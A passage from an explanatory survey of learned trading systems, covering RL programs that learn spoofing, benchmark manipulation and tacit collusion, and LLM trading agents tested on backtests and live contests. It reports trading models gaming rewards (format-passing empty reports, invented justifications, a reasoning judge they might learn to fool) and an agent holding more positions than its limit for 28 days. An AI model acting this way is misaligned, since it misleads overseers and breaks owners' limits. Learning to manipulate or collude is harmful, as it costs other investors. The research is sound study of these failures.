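Larger movements did not rescue it. Chen considers trades that gain or lose 1% and cost 0.1%. A program that is right 51.2% of the time, as this one was, can expect

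0.512 × 1% − 0.488 × 1% − 0.1% = −0.076%

per trade. It would have to be right 55% of the time to break even. The rule for survival repeated the mistake, because every profitable trade extended a program's life by the same 30 seconds, however small the profit.

A complete objective would probably have prevented many of the system's losses, because a program that counts its fees should refuse trades like these, but it would not have created a profit. Chen also blames a lack of information, since the networks saw only prices and volumes, not the orders behind them. Other faults contributed, including a rule that kept bailing out bankrupt programs and a tendency for all the programs to make the same bet. One short run is not enough to show how much of the 70% each fault caused.

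### Programs that never sold

Galaxy Empire had to find profitable trades, which is harder than carrying out an order, but Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026) found problems in execution too, in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*. Their programs had to sell 20 units of bitcoin in ten five-minute steps, using order-book data from the exchange Binance for January 2023. The researchers trained each design 100 times with different random starting points and tested every version on the same 500 sales from a later week.

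Selling with the standard learner cost 1.08 basis points on average, compared with 0.39 for selling in equal slices and 0.21 for selling everything at once. In 11 of the 100 training runs, the learner produced a program that never chose to sell in any test, so the simulator forced a sale at the deadline.

Part of the trouble was that the reward differed slightly from the score. The score was implementation shortfall, which compares each sale with the price at the start, while the reward compared it with the market price at the time of the sale. If the price falls from $100 to $99 while the program waits, and it then sells at $98.99, the reward counts a loss of 1 cent, but the true shortfall is $1.01. Waiting earned a reward of zero until the deadline, so the reward favored waiting over selling at a loss.

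Ardaiz and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of making the reward match the score, and also tried reducing the random experimentation that programs do while learning. In the original set-up, programs were still experimenting on at least 88% of their actions when training ended. At the rate experimentation was declining, it would have taken about 920,000 actions to reach the intended 1%, but training included at most 25,000.

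| Change to training | Standard learner: average cost | Runs that never sold | Larger network: average cost | Runs that never sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 12 of 100 | 1.01 | 7 of 100 |
| Matching reward | 0.05 | 0 of 30 | 1.11 | 21 of 30 |
| Less experimentation | 0.28 | 0 of 100 | 0.19 | 0 of 100 |
| Both | 1.08 | 19 of 30 | 1.12 | 10 of 30 |

(The first row differs slightly from the figures above because these runs used different hardware.)

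Matching the reward to the score greatly helped the standard learner but ruined the larger network's performance. The standard learner did worse with both changes than with either one alone. So a correct objective doesn't guarantee that training will find a good way to pursue it. This difficulty is separate from writing the goal down, and it arose in a job where firms can easily generate practice sales.

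The average also hid rare large losses. In the original tests, the standard learner's worst 5% of sales cost 111 basis points on average. On a $1 million sale, that is about $11,000, compared with an overall average of $108. The figure for equal slices was also high, at 74 basis points. A design that divided the work among eight specialist networks had the average cost that varied least between training runs, but its worst 5% of sales were the most expensive of all, at 122 basis points. The reward contained no risk weight, so it did not specifically discourage such losses.

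Ardaiz and colleagues warn against taking the improved figures as evidence that learned execution works. In their simulator, a sale had no effect on later prices, and an artificial penalty applied to sales in the last two steps. Selling at once therefore cost almost nothing, even though the order was about as large as all the visible offers to buy combined. A cost formula can only capture effects that are present in the market where the program trains, and this simulated market covered a single currency pair over two weeks.

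Some requirements are better as fixed rules than as terms in the reward. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out that a program with a better average shortfall may still be unacceptable if it sometimes fails to complete an order meant to reduce risk, and calls for hard controls on completion, credit and price. Price controls matter because a program designed only to keep pace with trading volume can go on selling into a collapse, as one did in the flash crash of 2010. But the bitcoin simulator already had a completion rule, and because that rule forced a sale at the deadline, a program could do nothing and still complete its order.

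## What systems learn when told only to make a profit

A simulated market can supply as many practice trades as a trading program needs, so if a well-practised program still behaves badly there, a shortage of data can't be the reason. This makes simulations a good way to test whether an incomplete objective does harm by itself.

### A benchmark worth moving

Many financial contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a published price calculated from trades in a market. Suppose a program owns contracts that gain $10,000 for every cent the benchmark rises, and it can raise the benchmark by a cent by losing $4,000 on its own trades. A program that counts only the profit on its trades would stop, but one that counts all its profit would continue because it gains $6,000 overall.

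In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a trader in this position among ordinary traders who followed very simple strategies. In one version, the trader learned its strategy through deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator gave up profit in the market and gained significantly more on its benchmark holdings. With this gain included, the traders as a group came out ahead. The losers were outsiders who had invested on the other side of the benchmark, so a regulator who added up only the traders' gains would have missed them.

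The experiment measured profit correctly, but the objective did not account for outsiders, and more training would have made the program better at taking their money.

### More data, more manipulation

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) measures how much data a program needs to learn such behaviour. In the paper's simulated market, large orders move the price less per share than small ones. An order ten times as large moves it only about 26% further. Real markets have a similar curve, though the simulated one is very flat. This curve allows a trader to buy and sell the same number of shares and still expect a profit, which comes entirely from the trader's own effect on the price.

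As a benchmark, the researchers used an optimiser that knew exactly how the market worked. They compared it with two kinds of trader that had to learn from data. One knew the right equations but had to estimate the numbers in them from 500 or 5,000 past orders. The other was a reinforcement learner that knew no equations and practised for 500 rounds. Each strategy then faced 1,000 new rounds. The average profits below are in ten-thousandths of a unit of cash:

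| Trader | High volatility | Medium volatility | Low volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Equations and 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Equations and 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Reinforcement learner, 500 rounds | 11 | 5 | 5 |

The learner's profits were statistically distinguishable from zero at medium and low volatility, but only about a fifth of those earned with full knowledge. At high volatility, even full knowledge produced no clear profit. The high setting is the realistic one, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on the volatility of Microsoft shares in 2018. The medium setting is less than a fifth as volatile.

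In these results, scarce data protected the market, although it is usually a drawback. At low volatility, attempted manipulation made a large loss, but it became profitable with ten times as many orders in the data. Collecting more data would therefore have made the misconduct worse.

The study is weaker evidence that a program will discover manipulation unprompted. Its published training formula differed from the cash profit that the researchers later tested. The formula rewarded the program for buying, and the rules forced it to sell everything at the last step, so the pattern of buying first and selling later was almost built in. Reversing the sign of the first term turns the formula into the cash from each trade, and with that version the program sold first. The researchers report test profits only for the original version. The program did learn how much to trade, since its orders became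 smaller during training.

Tsaknaki and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that is closer to unprompted discovery. In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which varies its strategies and keeps the successful ones, in an artificial market where other traders followed price trends. The algorithm arrived at a "pump and dump", driving up the price and then selling to the traders who followed. Other studies build in more of the misconduct. *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) gave its learner a ready-made manipulative action and examined when using it was profitable. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) models manipulation and wash trading (fake trading activity) by rewarding programs for following momentum and for trading a lot.

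### Spoofing from ordinary orders

Spoofing means placing orders to mislead other traders about supply or demand. It works because traders react to the orders they can see. In April 2023, traders on Nasdaq placed orders for the immediate sale of Apple shares about ten times as often when most visible orders were to sell as when most were to buy.

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas used such data to find out whether a market-making program would learn to spoof. The program could place small or large orders, and none of its possible actions was labelled as spoofing. Its reward was the usual one for market making, trading profit minus an inventory penalty. The researchers worked out the best strategy mathematically instead of training a particular program, so their result applies to any learner that finds that strategy.

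The tests covered six companies' shares, with the program acting every five seconds, every second or every half-second. In every case, the best strategy included spoofing at some values of the inventory penalty. A heavy enough penalty prevented spoofing, because another trader might accept the misleading order and leave the market maker with unwanted shares.

Owners include that penalty to control risk, not to prevent manipulation. An owner who reduced it to earn a little more could turn a lawful program into one that spoofs, without changing anything that seems related to the law. This is a practical reason to retest for misconduct after every change to the objective.

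The main version of the model assumes that a large order always tilts the visible balance of orders in the intended direction. Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that, for some shares, spoofing could still be profitable if the order worked only half the time, but for Cisco and Intel it had to work nearly always. The model also keeps other traders' reactions fixed, whereas real traders who were fooled repeatedly would presumably trust the visible orders less.

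### Two programs that stop competing

A program can also harm a market by trading too little. Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth $1 more than its usual price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 10 cents. Each one's profit is

profit = shares bought × (value − price)

| | Shares bought by each | Price rise | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | 67 cents | $1,111 |
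| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 2,500 | 50 cents | $1,250 |
| One breaks ranks | 3,750 and 2,500 | 62.5 cents | $1,406 and $938 |

Both speculators are better off if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. Human cartels usually resist this temptation by talking to each other. In their study of algorithmic collusion, Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with two reinforcement learners that could not communicate and had no information about whom they were trading against. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well every possible order has worked in every situation. Each had access to the asset's true value and was trained to maximise only its own profit.

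The researchers measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the cartel's:

collusion score = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the example, a profit of $1,215 each would give a score of (1,215 − 1,111) ÷ (1,250 − 1,111), or about 0.75. The learners reached this score when there was little noise trading, and earned about 10% more than they would have by competing.

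Three other measures capture the effect on the market:

- Price informativeness is the variance of the speculators' combined orders divided by the variance of noise traders' orders.
- Liquidity is 1 divided by the number of shares the market maker has to absorb for each extra share that noise traders buy or sell.
- Mispricing is the gap between an asset's true value and its average price at that value.

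If the speculators in the example stop competing and act as a cartel, their combined order falls from 6,667 shares to 5,000. Price informativeness depends on the square of the combined order, so it falls by 44%, while mispricing rises from 33 cents to 50 cents. In the simulations too, more collusion meant less informative prices, lower liquidity and more mispricing.

#### Punishment through the price

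When noise trading is light and many other investors ignore news about the asset's value, the last price reveals roughly how much the speculators traded. The learners learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because an unexpectedly large movement triggers a costly period of competition, which discourages each speculator from trading more aggressively than the others in the first place.

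To check this, Dou and colleagues forced one trained program to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more and its rival lost. In the next period both traded aggressively and both earned less than usual, and this response continued in weaker form for one more period. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the collusion score fell to zero. This is good evidence that the programs used the price to sustain their high profits.

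This result supports the view that the problem lies in the objective, because each program was effective at making a profit but its objective did not account for the market that was harmed.

#### Caution after bad luck

Heavy noise trading hides what the speculators are doing, so price triggers stop working. The programs still earned more than they would have by competing, because they had learned to trade too cautiously.

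A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose that aggressive trading really earns 12 on average and cautious trading earns 10. The program updates its estimate after each trade with

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest result

If bad luck produces a result of −28, the estimate for aggressive trading falls from 12 to 8. The program switches to cautious trading and rarely trades aggressively again, so it has little chance to correct the low estimate. If equally good luck produces a result of 52, the estimate rises to 16. The program then keeps trading aggressively, and further results bring the estimate back towards 12.

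Noise affects aggressive trades most, so the programs wrongly abandon those trades. When the researchers forced one program to deviate from its strategy in a noisy market, its rival did not punish it or respond in any other way, and the first program went straight back to its old strategy. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of price triggers. It also appeared at any level of noise when few investors ignored the news. The collusion score was high when noise was very low or very high, and lower in between.

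This second route fits the data explanation better. Each program could have earned more by trading aggressively, so it was failing at its objective. Random experimentation alone gave it about 1.3 million trials of each order size, but its update rule gave only 1% weight to each new result and let old ones fade. After 300 further trials of the same action in the same situation, everything learned earlier had only about 5% of the weight, so the program was using only a little of its data at a time. A longer memory reduces this bias and slows learning, though collusion persisted across the broad range of settings the researchers tried.

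### Would it happen in a real market?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. The first question is largely about wording, because the prices are less accurate whatever the cause is called. It is a stronger objection to calling the over-cautious programs collusive, and Dou and colleagues accept that some earlier researchers might not count a learning bias as collusion.

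A more serious objection is that simple learners in a stylised market may not represent learners in real markets. The main experiments had two speculators, ten possible asset values and 15 order sizes. The speculators knew each asset's value perfectly, and the statistical properties of the market never changed. Even so, the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to reach stable behaviour. At one period per second during normal trading hours, that would take between three and 8,500 years.

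Dou and colleagues reply that real firms also train programs in simulators, where they can run for billions of periods. They also found that giving the programs more information, such as a longer price history, strengthened collusion through price triggers. But their programs learned together from the start, whereas rival firms normally train separately. A program that has learned to punish one rival may meet another that reacts differently.

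In the spoofing study by Cartea and colleagues, two market-making programs trained offline sometimes coordinated their spoofing and sometimes got in each other's way, depending on the shares they held at the start. When they kept learning while trading, they learned to coordinate. Over-caution may carry over to separately trained programs more easily than price triggers, because it doesn't depend on a rival's response. The size of either effect in a real market is unknown.

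### Adding the law to the objective

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for manipulation from the reward. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) modelled an investor who weighs the gains from spoofing against expected fines, and found that larger fines led to less spoofing. The researchers derived the investor's strategy themselves, so the study did not test a learning program.

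*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tested a way to stop a trading agent from spoofing in a simulated exchange. An agent that maximised profit began spoofing without being told to. The experiment then added a second program, trained to recognise spoofing from the behaviour of a hand-written spoofer, and used its output to adjust the agent's rewards and actions. The agent stopped spoofing and stayed profitable, although spoofing would have earned more. This is encouraging, but the second program was trained on a single artificial spoofer, and a more capable agent might find a form of manipulation that it doesn't recognise.

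Suppose a manipulation earns $100 and the recogniser catches one case in 20. The penalty has to be more than

$100 ÷ 0.05 = $2,000

for each case it catches. If the agent finds a variant that the recogniser catches only once in 1,000 times, a penalty of $2,000 costs it $2 on average and leaves it $98 ahead. A larger penalty helps, but it also makes the agent avoid innocent orders that the recogniser might flag by mistake.

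Hall's proposal to train systems on the regulatory rule book would cover more kinds of misconduct than a single recogniser does, but none of these experiments has tried it. A reinforcement learner needs a score for each action, so someone would still have to turn the rules into judgements about particular orders. That would be hardest for rules that depend on a trader's purpose.

Another remedy is to hide the previous price from the trading systems. This stopped collusion through price triggers in the simulation, though few firms would want to trade without knowing recent prices.

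### Watching the orders

A regulator or exchange can use surveillance on every trader because it doesn't require access to anyone's reward formula. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on detailed order records from cryptocurrency exchanges. It uses the size of new orders and their distance from the best available price to predict how the price will move. This kind of method evaluates an order by its likely effect, so it can apply to both people and programs.

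Spoofing is still hard to find. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) points out that a great many other order updates can hide it. Suppose one sequence of orders in 10,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million sequences, it flags 99 real cases and about 10,000 innocent ones, so people have to investigate about a hundred alerts for each genuine case. Watching orders would also miss manipulation through words, which *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) studies.

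### Manipulation without intent

American futures law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with a program he had commissioned, and the programmer's testimony about what Coscia had asked for helped prove his intent. If a program learns to spoof after being told only to make a profit, prosecutors have no such request to use as evidence.

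The problem is worse in the Amazon share example from Cartea and colleagues' Nasdaq study, where spoofing was optimal only when the market maker would benefit if someone accepted the misleading order. The order would still mislead other traders, but a prosecutor could hardly argue that the market maker intended to cancel it.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation is better suited to learning programs because it covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals, whatever the trader intended. Criminal penalties generally still require intent. European rules also require firms to test their algorithms for unintended behaviour, so a regulator can hold a firm responsible for inadequate testing without proving that anyone intended to manipulate the market.

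Competition law is harder to apply to learned collusion. According to Dou and colleagues, the law looks for communication or shared intent, and their programs had neither. A firm that found the collusive pattern in its own records and kept the program running would be in a weaker legal position, because someone would then have chosen to continue.

None of these studies identifies a live trading program that taught itself to manipulate or collude. The cases regulators have punished involve people. In 2010, for example, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's regulator, fined nine traders at Trillium Brokerage Services for spoofing. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because investigators can see a firm's orders much more easily than its reward formulas, and they would see almost nothing unusual if two programs each traded a little too cautiously.

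## Language-model agents as investors

The programs that learned to spoof and collude were each maximising a formula that left out the law. The owner of a language-model agent can describe in words aims that are hard to turn into a formula. The model has also read a vast amount about companies and markets, which might make up for short price histories. Tests so far give some support to the idea that general models can ease the problem of unclear goals, but very little to the idea that they can ease the problem of scarce data.

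### From a headline to an order

Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, divide an agent's work into taking in information, remembering past decisions, reasoning and sending orders. The benchmark that Wang (2026) presents in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* uses a simple version:

1. After the close of every fifth trading day, an ordinary program writes a prompt. It describes the market, the agent's cash and holdings, and 56 large American companies, with recent returns, technical indicators and up to three headlines for each.
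2. The model replies with a list of orders, such as buying a share until it makes up 10% of the portfolio. An empty list leaves everything as it is.
3. The program skips orders for shares that don't exist and fills the rest at the next day's opening price, minus trading costs.
4. The new holdings go into the next prompt.

In this design, the model does not change between decisions, so the agent can use only what is in the prompt and what the model learned in training. The prompt's contents can greatly affect results. In *LiveOption* (2026), a test of option trading published in September, removing the description of the agent's current portfolio from the prompt roughly tripled its average maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak.

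### Trading contests

The early tests on fresh data used models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of these tests. In StockBench, most agents failed to beat buying and holding shares over several months. In AI-Trader, general intelligence didn't automatically make a model good at trading. In Agent Market Arena, the system built around a model affected profits more than the choice of model did.

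*The market is not an algorithmic problem* (Botes, 2026) describes a live contest with worse results. Eight models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, each received $10,000 to trade American technology shares for two weeks. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same prompt, one model made 1,418 trades and another made 158. An instruction like "trade these shares for profit" evidently leaves many decisions to the model.

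Botes, who runs a financial firm and thinks trading needs people, argues that models' limitation is that they can't judge unprecedented situations, not that they lack data. This is close to an argument about data, though, since an unprecedented situation has no past examples.

Later results are not much better. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest that began on 19 November 2025, in which each agent had $10,000 of simulated money and could trade American shares and funds every hour. Models that were good at explaining finance often missed important events and struggled to make money. In *LiveOption*, typical returns were negative in every task, from trading options that expire the same day to protecting an existing portfolio.

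In a live test, no agent can have seen the outcomes in advance, but the test can't be repeated under the same conditions. LiveTradeBench, another 2025 test, ran for 50 days, and models released later can't trade those days live. *LiveMACE* (October 2026) compares several agent designs in the same live markets, so they at least all face the same news. A repeatable test has to use historical data.

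### Backtests that contain the future

A backtest can let an agent see news too early. Suppose a company publishes good results at 16:05, five minutes after the American market closes. If a researcher matches news to prices by date alone, the agent reads the headline and buys at the 16:00 price, which was set before the news came out.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule for 2026 that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% a trade over 444 trades. With headlines released at the right minute and trades made at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% a trade. All the apparent profit in the date-matched test came from trades on 178 headlines published after the close, which seemed to earn 1.03% each, while the remaining trades lost an average of about 0.16%.

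A model's training data may also include what happened during the backtest period. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, no market data and asked how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the shares had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking. For periods after its training data ended in February 2026, the correlation was 0.25, and the sample was too small to distinguish that from zero. A backtest on 2022 would therefore have overstated how well the model could predict share movements in a real market.

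Many published results don't rule out such problems. Researchers reported keeping training and test periods in the right order for 50 of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, and including explicit trading costs for 47.

### Returns without skill

Wang's benchmark releases each headline at the minute of publication and runs each period with real company names and again with disguised ones. It covers the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. The six models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Llama 3.2 3B. Haiku 5.5's training data run to June 2026, so the results are recent, but none of the six is among the largest models available.

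The benchmark separates skill from exposure to the market. If shares return 12% and cash returns 4%, an agent that keeps 70% of its money in typical shares should earn

0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 4% = 9.6%

without any skill. Wang makes a similar adjustment for holding smaller companies, growth companies and recent winners, and calls what remains alpha. In 91 runs, no agent had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return.

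This result alone would be weak evidence, because a year is too short to detect even a good strategy. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points. But Wang also compared each decision with buying or selling a random share from the same industry on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill.

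All five models that traded more than a few times preferred the shares with the most positive headlines. However, the correlation between a share's news score and its return relative to the market over the next five days was only 0.004. When Wang removed the headlines from two models' prompts, or replaced them with another company's, the agents earned just as much. A simple trend-following rule earned more than any of the agents.

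These failures suggest that the models lacked useful information. Their goal, a good return, was easy to measure, and they evidently understood which news was good, but other investors had already moved the price by the time the models could trade. Neither better instructions nor more headlines of the same kind would have fixed this. An owner with private research might do better with the same agent.

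### Rewarding profit and rewarding reasons

A developer can train a model to trade instead of relying on a general one, but it is hard to decide what to reward. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trade-R1* that rewarding realised profit teaches a model to exploit volatility and past winners, because a lucky trade earns as much reward as a well-reasoned one. The model then invents reasons for its choices.

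Their remedy is to check the reasoning as well. The model reads a day's financial news, picks shares and explains its choices. A search program finds the passages about those shares, and a second language model gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the evidence supports the decision. The average of the three is the reasoning score, s. If r is the return above the market index over the next ten days,

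reward = r × (0.5 + s) after a profit

reward = r × (2 − s) after a loss

A profit of 4% earns a reward of 6 with perfect reasoning and 2 with worthless reasoning. A loss of 4% brings a penalty of 4 with perfect reasoning and 8 with worthless reasoning. Sun and colleagues also tried multiplying the return by the reasoning score, but this lets the model avoid the penalty for a loss by reasoning badly, since worthless reasoning reduces it to zero. With that formula, the average reasoning score was 0.71 on profitable choices and 0.58 on losing ones. With the first formula, it stayed at about 0.97 even on losing choices.

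They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025, and tested it from July to October 2025 on Chinese and American shares:

| Reward used in training | Return, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.6% | 16.9% | 0.90 |
| Profit only | 37.6% | 12.6% | 0.44 |
| Profit plus a fixed bonus for reasoning | 39.4% | 11.4% | 0.96 |
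| Profit scaled by reasoning | 37.8% | 15.3% | 0.97 |
| Market index | 17.9% | 10.4% | – |

Rewarding the model only for profit halved its reasoning score and raised its rate of invented facts from about 2% to 23%. The objective was at fault because the reward didn't depend on whether the model's explanations were true. More market data would not have made the model more truthful.

The results are weaker evidence of better investing. In the American market, the untrained model earned more than every trained version. Training on profit scaled by reasoning beat training on profit alone there by 2.7 percentage points, but with five training runs of each, that is only about 1.4 standard errors. The models earned higher returns than the Chinese index but took enough extra risk that the index's Sharpe ratio, 3.3, was higher than that of any model in the comparison. The weak transfer from China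 to America looks like a data problem, since a year contains only about 24 separate ten-day periods, all from one stretch of market history.

The reasoning score is also a proxy, because it measures whether an explanation agrees with the news, not whether the news predicts anything. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to fool the judge.

#### Tidy reports with nothing in them

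Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran into this kind of problem while developing *Trading-R1*, a model that writes an investment report and ends with one of five ratings from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Their early version, Trading-R0, received a single reward for both the format of its report and the success of its rating. The format rules covered features such as the number and length of sections and the use of quotations. The model learned to produce short, repetitive reports that passed the format checks. Some had perfect headings and bullet points, but the analysis was nonsensical or missing.

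The format was a proxy for careful thought, and the model learned to meet it without that thought. More examples would not have helped. Xiao and colleagues loosened the rules and taught the tasks in stages, first structure, then the use of evidence to support claims, and finally the rating.

The later reward still checks whether a claim comes with a quotation and a source, but not whether the quotation supports it. In a published sample about Microsoft, the model calculates a price-to-earnings ratio of 131.5, then considers about 12, and settles on 47 after guessing that an earnings figure of $9 a share covered a full year. The finished report cites the $9 figure with its source and calls the valuation reasonable.

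Even the reward for the rating may not match its designers' intention. They wanted to punish false optimism more than false pessimism, because markets fall faster than they rise. In the published table of rewards, however, the penalty is 2.00 for a "strong buy" before a severe fall and 2.25 for a "strong sell" before a strong rise. This may be only a printing error, but it shows how easily a precise objective can reverse what its designers intended.

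The language model Trading-R1 gained 8.1% on Nvidia and 3.3% on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 in a backtest from June to August 2024. The paper compared these results with those of other language models, but not with simply holding the shares. Xiao and colleagues left those three months out of the training data, but they trained the model on later months up to May 2025, which could have revealed what came next. The 100,000 training examples consist of about 20 versions of each of some 5,000 pairs of a company or fund and a date, so they are less varied than they sound. Xiao and colleagues recommend the model for research support, not for high-stakes decisions.

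### Rules in the prompt

Language-model agents are much better at following explicit rules. When Wang added an instruction to hold 30% cash in "uncertain" or "risk-off" markets, GPT-5.6 Luna reduced the share of its portfolio in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. The share was lower with the rule than without it in all six pairs of runs, and the maximum drawdown fell by 9.4 points.

This is useful to an owner who wants less risk and can say how much less. It doesn't show that a model can work out what "prudently" means, because the prompt already labelled each market as risk-on, neutral, uncertain or risk-off. The agent only had to match each label to a number, which a few lines of code could have done. A harder test would give agents a vague aim and ask the owners, without showing them the returns, whether the portfolios matched what they had meant.

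Naja and colleagues, who work for the trading-agent developer Hygentra, examined rule-following over a longer period in four of the company's own agents. The agents opened and closed 2,627 positions, mainly in cryptocurrencies, between 12 February and 27 August 2026. About 18% of these were real orders and the rest were simulated at live prices. Each position had a stop, a price at which the system would sell to limit the loss, and 97.5% of the total losses fell within the stops.

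That figure reflects the surrounding software more than the language model. The model chose the stops, but an ordinary program executed them. For part of August, while engineers were moving the system, a configuration setting disabled the automatic stops, which even a well-behaved model could not have prevented.

The limit of five open positions is a better test, because an agent was able to exceed it at least once. The agents stayed within it in 23 of 24 runs. In the other run, one agent held as many as seven positions and stayed over the limit for 28 days. That agent also ended with the highest average profit per trade, so an owner who looked only at profits would have had no reason to investigate.

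Following their rules did not make the agents profitable either. The agent that followed price momentum kept to its rules about as well as the others but lost an average of 0.043% per trade. The rules limited its losses but did not help it find profitable trades, and it would have lost money even if every losing trade had closed exactly at its stop.

### Copying others and thinking alike

An agent that serves its owner well may still harm the market if many funds use similar models. One worry is herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, with four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They had the models repeat a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals, in which an asset is worth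 either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

Across the main versions of the experiment, the models acted on their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their signals in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when they did, they traded against the crowd.

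This looks reassuring, but part of the reason was a mistake. In one round, several sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, and a model considered what to do after a bad signal. It reasoned that a bad signal leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, so the asset was worth 30 and cheap at 15.52. It had overlooked what the earlier sales revealed. The price already implied a 15.52% chance, and a bad signal reduces that further:

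odds = (0.1552 ÷ 0.8448) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.079

which is a probability of about 7%. The asset was therefore worth about 7, and the right decision was to sell. The models resembled the "cursed" people in the theory by Dou and colleagues, who use their private signals but learn nothing from the price.

Instructions changed how often the models followed the crowd. In a version of the experiment where following the crowd is often profitable, Hansen and Lee told the models when it would be. The models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A change of wording that should have made no difference also had a large effect. When red stood for good news and green for bad, very few of the models' decisions were rational. An owner who instructs a model in words can therefore also introduce unintended associations.

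In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) simulated markets with models of the same generation and found that the agents' strategies generally varied less than people's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept prices close to the asset's true value, while Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 produced bubbles.

Agents can also act alike without copying each other, simply because they react in the same way to the same information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, published in September. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained. If N models' remaining actions each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

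variance of the average action = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so the correlation was about 0.48. Averaging eight such models reduces the variance only to about 0.011, while eight independent models would reduce it to 0.003.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Buying models from several companies may therefore provide less diversity than it appears. However, the link with capability is based on 21 pairs from only seven models, so the pairs are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

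Similar behaviour is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues put Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Gemini 2.0 Flash model into separate simulated markets with traders who bought and sold at random. The agents could see an accurate estimate of the asset's value, and the more of them there were, the closer the price stayed to that value.

The researchers then showed every agent eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only language-model agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. This was a severe test because the comments all agreed and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, whereas some investors in a real market would have read something else.

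The fault here was in the agents' information. The agents were trying to trade towards the true value, but more comments from the same source would have made matters worse, though an independent source could have helped. A regulator would also see a gap in the objective, because no agent's instructions covered what would happen if all the others made the same trade.

Central banks are preparing a more controlled comparison. *Project Logos* (2026), a project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, is building a simulated market in which some portfolio managers are language models and others follow coded rules. The project, still under way in June 2026, will examine how the language models interpret information, allocate money and respond to limits, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. Including coded rules matters because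 they can also make funds act together, so language models add to that danger only if they behave more alike than the programs they replace.

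## Human, automated and mixed trading compared

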